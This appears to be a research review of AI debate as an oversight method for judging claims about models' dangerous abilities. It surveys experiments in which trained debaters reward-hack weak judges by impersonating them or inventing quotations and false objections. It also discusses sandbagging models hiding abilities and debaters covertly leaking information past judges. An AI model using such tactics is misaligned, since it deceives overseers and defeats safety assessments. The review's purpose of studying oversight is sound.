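When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at lying. When it was the consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so they had less need of an opponent to expose its lies.

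Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the researchers used a second prompt to select the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words and could again use verified quotations. The researchers screened 30 recruits and kept 21 as judges.

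These judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) had suggested that the 84% Michael and colleagues achieved on QuALITY might leave little room for easy improvement, though Michael and colleagues had also excluded questions that a sentence or two could settle. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it chose poor quotations.

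Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript. The judges' confidence was informative, however. Those who read finished transcripts were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### What the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They ran one version with only arguments, one with only quotations and one with both. Without quotations, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because lying was easier. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so letting the debaters add their own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. This fits the 2022 finding that excerpts helped people and arguments did not.

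Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. They expect useful debates in other fields to need their own evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

The opponent still matters when quotations are available. Consultants could quote the story too, but a dishonest one would leave out whatever contradicted its answer. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

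### Judges who already have an opinion

The staff of an AI company may well have views about whether their new model is dangerous, whereas few people have views about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them to judge claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. They cited references that the researchers had supplied, and the judges could ask them questions.

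Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the advantage for mainstream judges arose because consultants misled them, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

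Judges were harder to correct when they started out more confident. Those who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one after 61.5% of debates if their initial confidence was below 40%, but after only 33.3% if it was at least 70%. An assessor who is sure that a model cannot do something might be similarly hard to persuade, even by an honest debater with good evidence.

Sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream group before the debates (62.0% against 64.2%), so their general views seem to have had little effect on their answers to these claims. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether debate corrects biased judges than its design suggests. The judges were also overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering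 50% would score 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, higher than the people they imitated.

### Technical questions without a source text

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The debaters had no hidden text and relied on what they already knew. The 507 participants had no special expertise, and those in the single-judge conditions each judged one debate or consultancy.

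The researchers chose statements that a mistaken general belief would make more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy on such aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than limiting an existing market. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. However, the two groups started ten points apart, and if the debate group's low starting score was partly bad luck, its accuracy might have risen somewhat without any debate. The final scores differ by about nine points, but with roughly a hundred people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The experiment therefore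 gives better evidence that debate improved accuracy than that debate was more effective than consultancy.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not help, as judges in discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. A developer might therefore do better to collect several independent verdicts than to have a committee agree on one.

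The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it.

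Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, rather than when they have to revise a belief. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already. Similarly, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, for AI judges of code and logic problems, it mattered whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters who have studied the assessed model would know many things the judge does not, which is encouraging, but the judge would still need a reason to believe them.

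### The effect of persuasive style

A judge can also respond to a debater's style instead of its evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same facts and could not invent new ones. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment.

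On average, the style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it. It helped whether that side was right or wrong. The effects might cancel out if both debaters used the style equally well, but otherwise the verdict would depend partly on which debater used it better.

Debate is supposed to let an opponent point out manipulation, but the opponent in this experiment had no chance to do so because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. The 88 participants who could identify the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent who drew attention to the manipulation might therefore reduce its effect, although the participants who noticed it may have been better judges.

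Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. A typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect than these selected debates, though a debater that had learned from thousands of verdicts how to persuade people might have more.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The two stories in which the honest debater spoke first may just have been easier. Overall, judges were right about half the time. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

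### How much a verdict would be worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a judge decides after a debate that it does not. The last column below gives the chance that the model has the ability anyway, if the judge is as accurate as the people in each experiment and errs equally often in both directions.

| Study | Evidence the debaters could show | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Chance of the ability after a verdict of "cannot" |
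|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 78% | 88% | 5.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 74% | 84% | 7.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to references | 60% | 70% | 15.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only their own arguments | 49% | 58% | 24.0% |

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a model can be cleared only when the chance that it is dangerous is below 4.8%. Even the most accurate judges could not clear the model by that standard. Their more confident verdicts could, since an accuracy of 94% would lower that chance to 2.7%. A developer could therefore accept only confident verdicts and apply the default to the rest, if it had checked how often confident judges are wrong about this kind of question. Michael and colleagues' judges needed to be at least 95% sure to be right 88%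 of the time.

Judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all four experiments, while their accuracy with debate ranged from 58% to 88%. This suggests that having an opponent improves accuracy by roughly the same amount in each setting, and that the final accuracy depends more on the evidence. But the experiments also differed in their questions, debaters and judges, and the four results have wide margins of error and could agree by coincidence.

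### How claims about abilities differ from questions about stories

The experiments with the most accurate judges all used a text that contained the answer. For a claim about a model's abilities, the nearest equivalent is the record of the assessors' tests. Debaters could quote from the logs, and software could confirm that the quotations were genuine. This would prevent a dishonest debater from inventing a test result, but it could still misrepresent what a real one meant. For example, if a log shows that the model stopped at step 12 of an attack, one debater could say that the model lacked the skill and the other that it had a poor prompt, and the log would be consistent with both explanations.

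Debaters can also prove that something is absent from a story. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, the question is about the main concern of an alien spaceship, and the wrong answer mentions bounty hunters. The debater arguing for the right answer points out that the story never mentions any. Both debaters can read the whole story, so if this were false, the opponent could refute it with one quotation. When the claim is that a model lacks an ability, there is no complete text to search, so an opponent's failure to refute it is much weaker evidence.

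Judging a model's dangerous abilities also requires expertise that Khan and colleagues' judges did not need. Those judges lacked only the story, and once they saw the right passage, they could understand it as well as anyone. A judge without training in virology might read a genuine quotation from a model's laboratory plan and not know whether the plan would work. The honest debater would have to explain why a step fails, and the judge would again have to choose between two explanations that it could not check.

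When the debate is about a model's abilities, the judge can sometimes order a test, which was not possible in any of these experiments. The judges could sometimes ask questions, but the answers were only more statements from the debaters, and Khan and colleagues found that asking questions did not make judges more accurate. If the debaters disagree about whether a poor prompt caused the failure at step 12, someone can run the model with a better one. A success would show that the prompt was the problem, even to a judge who did not understand the attack. The judge cannot order a test if the task is too dangerous, slow or expensive to run.

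The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues probably comes closest to a debate about a task that nobody can run. Its judges had to assess unfamiliar technical claims without a text that settled them, and many started with a misleading belief. But the statements concerned established facts, the arguments did not require long chains of reasoning, and no experts verified the answers. Where good test records exist, the COVID-19 experiment may be a better guide, because its debaters could cite outside evidence to judges who already had opinions. Those two experiments had the lowest accuracies in the table, so the 84% and 88% from the reading questions are probably too high for most debates about dangerous abilities.

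### What a direct experiment could look like

Researchers could test debate on claims about a model's abilities without using a dangerous ability. They would need models whose abilities they knew but the judges did not. For example, they could invent a small programming language that no existing model had seen and make two versions of the same model. They would teach the language to one version, then train it to fail at the language unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The other version would never learn the language.

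Both versions would fail ordinary tests, but only one would have the ability. The claim would have to rule out prompts or fine-tuning that taught the language, since otherwise both versions might be able to learn it. Judges would say how likely it was that a given version could write working programs, under one of four conditions:

- They see only the records of failed tests.
- They also question a consultant.
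- They read a debate in which both sides can quote the records.
- They read the same kind of debate and can order a few new test runs.

In some debates, the researchers could tell the debaters which version they were arguing about and, if that version had the ability, the secret phrase. In others, the debaters would have to work this out from the records and their own tests, as they would in a real assessment. If judges did well only when the debaters were told the answer, the main weakness would be in what debaters can discover, not in how people judge. The researchers could also give half the judges a misleading reason to expect one answer, to see whether debate corrects them.

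Such an experiment would need about 290 independent verdicts per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. The researchers should also report missed abilities separately from false alarms, because a developer cares more about the misses. If judges considered 59 debates about versions that had the ability and never decided that a version lacked it, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such cases.

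To test whether people can judge arguments about virology, researchers could use a harmless technical field in which experts know the answers and the judges do not. An experiment with an invented language would not show this. Researchers would also need debaters of several strengths, since a developer's debaters may be much further ahead of the judge than GPT-4 Turbo was.

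## What happens when the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Researchers can control the gap in ability between judge and debaters more easily when the judge is a weaker AI model than when it is a human. In experiments with AI judges, the size of this gap has mattered less than whether the debaters knew something the judge could use.

### Hidden information and superior skill

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate in front of judges ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). They took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was skill.

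Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every question set, but consultancy is a deliberately weak baseline. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters had an article to quote, although judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the other sets, debate had a small advantage or none over judges answering alone.

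Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argued for the answer it believed, which is closer to asking a strong model for its honest opinion. A judge who heard only the adviser was equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones.

Hiding a text from the judge does not test whether the judge can follow a stronger model's reasoning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training Llama 3 8B to win debates about stories the judge could not read raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. But the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a much more capable model than the debaters.

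When questions are hard, a judge can do no better than chance after a debate, even if no information is hidden from it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weaker judges in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, the judges chose correctly 49.2% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their answers. This method assumes that the models are honest. If two copies of an assessed model were both trying to hide an ability, they could agree that the model lacked it.

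### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one as the gap between them grows. They used the Elo system, which turns the results of chess games into ratings. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other system's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

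Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

These ratings apply to one game. Each model also has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines showing how a model's rating in each game depends on its general rating. A line can be flat at the bottom, where models are too weak to play, and at the top, where extra ability no longer helps.

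In the debate game run by Engels and colleagues, judges with higher general ratings did better on questions about common misconceptions, but debaters with higher general ratings were no harder to judge. They had expected the debaters' ratings not to matter because the debaters work against each other, so a better liar also faces a better opponent. If the same were true of claims about a model's abilities, a judge would lose little accuracy as the debaters improved. But the better judges may have known more of the answers already, which would not help with a question that no judge can answer alone.

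Engels and colleagues also analysed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so three links that each hold 90% of the time give a 73% chance of success. For a gap of 400 general points between the first overseer and the last system, they calculated that a chain with the best number of links would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding sabotage in code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated AI escape. These rates fall further when the last system is stronger.

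Debate seems to do far better than the other three games partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. As the gap between the debaters and the judge grows, the judge's estimated accuracy falls towards 50%, at which point the verdict contains no information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a judge who is right 51.7% of the time decides that it does not, the chance falls only to 28.6%.

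The result for a gap of 400 points is more a warning about very large gaps than a forecast. It is an extrapolation, because Engels and colleagues tested models that spanned only 274 points of general rating. They also used only 20 questions from each of four sets.

### When a critic helps the judge

The general gap between debaters and judge may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One copy of the stronger model, the solver, proposed an answer. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After both had spoken further, the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

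The critic could agree with the solver, so this format is less adversarial than a debate in which the two sides must disagree. The format also makes consultancy harder to beat, because the solver always defends an answer it chose itself.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for wrong answers and one for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answers the judge called wrong that really were wrong, and R is the share of all wrong answers that the judge caught. The score for right answers is calculated in the same way. A judge that agrees with everything scores poorly on this measure. If 60.8% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8%.

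| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
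| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the skill gap between judge and debaters does not explain in which ones it helped. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and was 50 points behind its debaters, yet it gained as much as the larger Qwen judge, which was less than nine points behind. That Qwen judge's gain fell to 7.3 points when the prompt gave simpler instructions.

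The successful pairings had two features that Elasky and colleagues together call a usable advantage. First, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own working in consultancies, but tended to summarise the critic's claims when a critic was present. Both features were missing in the same two pairings, so it is unclear from this experiment whether one matters more. Elasky and colleagues describe the link between a usable advantage and success as a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings.

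Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. A good critic gave the judge something specific to try, such as an input that made the program fail. The later speeches had no measurable benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, the judges in these pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time.

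### Checking the critic or copying it

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 paper by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. The researchers also became more doubtful about the judges, which they thought were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly how often it reached the right verdict, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Still, this judge had worked through the problem itself in nearly all the debates where its verdict was correct, so a judge that appears to check an argument may still accept a bad one.

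A commenter pointed out that macro-F1 could favour debate just because judges agree with the solver more often in consultancies. The researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers. The five gains remained, including one of 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

Some of these gains look smaller when compared with a judge that saw only the solver's answer. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6% after debate and 68.2% after consultancy, but 75.0% with the answer alone, so debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.6% after debate and 71.9% with the answer alone, so the critic did help there.

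### Training debaters against a weaker judge

The debaters in most of these experiments were following a prompt. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts can also learn what misleads the judge, which is called reward hacking when it earns rewards for bad answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment that trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve 66.7% of new problems by itself. The model it was judging soon did better.

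Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less and less correlated with whether the answers were right. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

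Kenton and colleagues also trained the model directly on the true answers, which gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%. Adding a critic had raised the peak from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to that figure. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. The stability may matter more, since a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

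Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction such as their word limit on critiques, critics will exploit the judge by default. They compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues trained could solve most of its problems before training. The critic would therefore have had few real errors to report, so it may have had more to gain from inventing them.

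This failure is worse for an ability assessment than for training. The solver improved despite the spurious objections, which may be enough for a developer who only wants a better solver, but an assessor needs the verdict to be right. If a critic could defeat every claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability by raising harsh but empty objections, the judge would conclude that every model was dangerous, and the debates would not help the developer tell which ones were.

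Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the stronger one. Elasky and colleagues may have found no benefit from replies because their critics were not trained to win and could agree with the solver, so there were fewer false claims to expose.

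Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many arguments and favouring those that worked best on the judge. On programming and formal proofs, adding a critic reduced the solver's ability to exploit a weak judge, but choosing the critic's most effective attacks made no measurable difference. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic not trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and suggests that it may not have optimised the solver enough for a stronger critic to matter.

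Being able to identify correct solutions was not enough to convince the judge either. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

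### What a critic would have to know about the assessed model

These training experiments and the tests by Elasky and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that pass or fail tests and mathematics problems with known solutions. The researchers could therefore measure whether the critic was better than the judge, and a careful judge could often confirm an objection itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that on questions without such answers, a judge may have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from reasoning that is only plausible.

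Elasky and colleagues' result suggests that when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, a critic helps only if it knows something about that model that the judge does not. A critic that reads the same test records and interprets them no better than the judge adds nothing, however good it is at other tasks. A critic might have an advantage if it had run its own tests or could see that a plan the assessors dismissed as nonsense would work. A copy of the assessed model would not necessarily have this advantage, because models often predict their own success poorly.

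The first debater should defend the claim that the model lacks the ability. Critics mainly helped judges reject wrong answers, so the errors the critic catches would then be missed dangers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a judge working alone accepts 25% of false inability claims and 80% of true ones. The judge clears 75 dangerous models and 560 harmless ones, so 11.8% of the cleared models are dangerous. A critic that lowered the 25% by ten percentage points, the largest reduction that Elasky and colleagues found, would lower this share to 7.4%. That is still above 4.8%, the highest acceptable share if a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

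If the critic is free to agree, a sandbagging model in that role can also easily hide its abilities by endorsing the claim that it lacks them, and a judge that copies the critic will accept the claim. Requiring the critic to object removes this option, but the critic could still deliberately raise weak objections.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on the relevant kind of question before relying on debate. For ability claims, assessors could collect old test records in which a model failed, including some where it later succeeded with better elicitation, as GPT-4 Turbo did with buffer overflows. The judge and the critic would separately identify which failures reflected a real lack of ability. If the critic did no better than the judge, a debate between such models would probably not help. The assessors could also insert false objections to see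 whether the judge noticed.

A test of the critic on records of earlier models' failures would have to leave out cases the critic might have read about during training. Even then, a critic that did well would have shown only that it understood how earlier models fail. A model stronger than all of them might fail, or pretend to fail, in ways those records do not contain.

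## Settling a claim without putting dangerous knowledge in the transcript

To prove that a model can design a weapon, a debater would have to show a weapon design, and everyone who reads the transcript would then have it. A responsible developer would not allow this.

This restriction hurts only the debater arguing that the model has the ability, because the debater arguing "cannot" relies mainly on records of failure, which are usually safe to show. It also makes the absence of a visible success weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, so a judge who forgets about the restriction will clear models too readily. In the earlier example, seeing no success lowered the probability of the ability from 30% to 7.9%. If the restriction hides half of all successes from the judge, seeing none should lower it only to 20.5%.

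### What honest debaters can give away

Debaters can reveal information that nobody asked for, even if they say only true things and the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who privately believes that neglected maintenance caused the damage can choose true evidence that hints at this and still win.

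In this model, a debater has two objectives. Φ is its success at the task, here its chance of winning. Ψ is how many bits of information the transcript gives the judge about some hidden fact. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is how much it values the disclosure, while keeping its chance of winning above a set minimum.

Holland and colleagues apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for people who disagree. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and a shared random number turns her estimate into a bit. Bob objects if her estimate differs from his by at least 1/(2d), where d is about 150K and K is the factor by which small errors can grow. He has to tolerate smaller differences because both of them estimate from samples. Alice can exploit this by raising every estimate by a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true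 and lowering it by Δ if it is false.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives the answer she defends. The information she discloses grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until she has disclosed the whole fact. This leak is slow. With K = 1, the largest such Δ is 1/2,400, so for a single yes-or-no fact, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps.

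Another of their examples is closer to the problem with witnesses. A program searches a list for a marked entry and returns the first one it finds. Its answer is always correct, but three quarters of the time it comes from whichever half of the list holds most of the marked entries. If the two halves are equally likely to be the one with most of them, a single answer reveals about 0.19 bits of information about which half that is. Seeing one prompt that brings out a dangerous ability could similarly help a reader find others.

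As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's errors have leaned in the same direction over the last W steps. Under this rule, Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if she shifts her estimates by 1/(d√W) or more, but still wins at least three in five if her estimates are honest. A window of 256 steps can catch a shift of 1/(16d). However, the judge has more to check, and Alice could presumably avoid this objection by alternating the direction of her shifts according to a code.

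These theorems are about a debater that wants to leak information, and nobody has tested them on real models. But in a debate about a dangerous ability, the most revealing argument is often also the most convincing, so even a debater that cares only about winning (λ = 0) has a reason to make it.

### Four ways to present a witness

A developer has at least four ways to keep dangerous details out of the transcript. Each one requires somebody to take something on trust.

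| Method | What the judge sees | What somebody has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proxy task | The full record of a different task | That the proxy matches the dangerous task |
| Contained test | Only whether the model passed | That the test and its scoring were sound |
| Cleared judge | Everything | The judge, since nobody else can check the verdict |
| Redaction | A record with passages removed | That the missing passages would not change the verdict |

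### Harmless substitutes

Barnett and Thiergart require proxy tasks to be ones that any model capable of the real task could also do, so failing one supports the debater arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The opposing debater needs tasks that only a model capable of the real task could pass, and harmless tasks of that kind are much harder to find.

Suppose that 90% of models with a dangerous ability pass a proxy task, and so do 40% of models without it. If the judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, a failure lowers that probability to 6.7%, but a pass raises it only to 49%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, cautions that a higher score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry knowledge does not by itself show that a model can make chemical weapons.

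A proxy closer to the dangerous task would be better evidence but more dangerous to show in the transcript. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests based on work with harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them, but its tests cover only knowledge and experimental design, and omit other abilities that could matter in real use.

The debaters may therefore end up arguing about the proxy instead of the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes rating tasks on several dimensions of similarity, then checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on a similar one. This would give the judge some evidence, but the step from safe tasks to dangerous ones would remain untested. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. For this reason, both debaters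 should have to accept or challenge the proxy before anyone runs it.

### Reporting only pass or fail

The developer could instead run the dangerous task in a closed environment and tell the judge only whether the model succeeded. One result reveals little about the method, but several together can reveal more. If a debater can choose which approaches each test covers, ten yes-or-no results are enough to identify one approach out of 1,024.

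The judge also has to trust whoever scored the test. A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust, because it can show that a statement is true without revealing why. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, built a tool that lets security analysts prove they know of a flaw in a program without describing it. Publishing a flaw could harm the program's users, but the company that makes the program may ignore a private warning.

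Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe how Google used such a proof. Its researchers had found that a future quantum computer could break a common kind of encryption with about a twentieth of the hardware previously thought necessary. They kept their designs secret and published a proof that a checking program had run each one on 9,024 random inputs and confirmed its result and the computing resources it needed.

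About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that Google's checker accepted. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company exploited bugs in the checker to report a design that used none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's own designs needed at least 2.1 million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the checker. The rules of a debate should likewise let the opponent inspect the scoring program, or a dishonest debater could win by exploiting its flaws.

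*The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that another researcher matched Google's secret designs within about two months by combining ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney, who worked on the original designs, now thinks the team should have published openly, because announcing a secret solution attracts attention and reveals that one exists. Similarly, reporting only that a model passed a dangerous task could alert criminals that the model is worth stealing.

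### Cleared judges and redacted transcripts

A judge with a security clearance could read the whole transcript. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a similar arrangement with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

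To test the filter, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from the agency's examples, and the agency checked the results. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. But in real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about current events. A debate that used only artificial examples could mislead in the same way.

A judge cleared to see the dangerous material can consider all the evidence, so using one may be the best way to get the right verdict. But few people have both the clearance and the expertise, which makes it harder to collect several independent verdicts. Everyone else has to accept the verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

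Redaction lets more people see part of the evidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

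METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That statement leaves readers with much less to take on trust.

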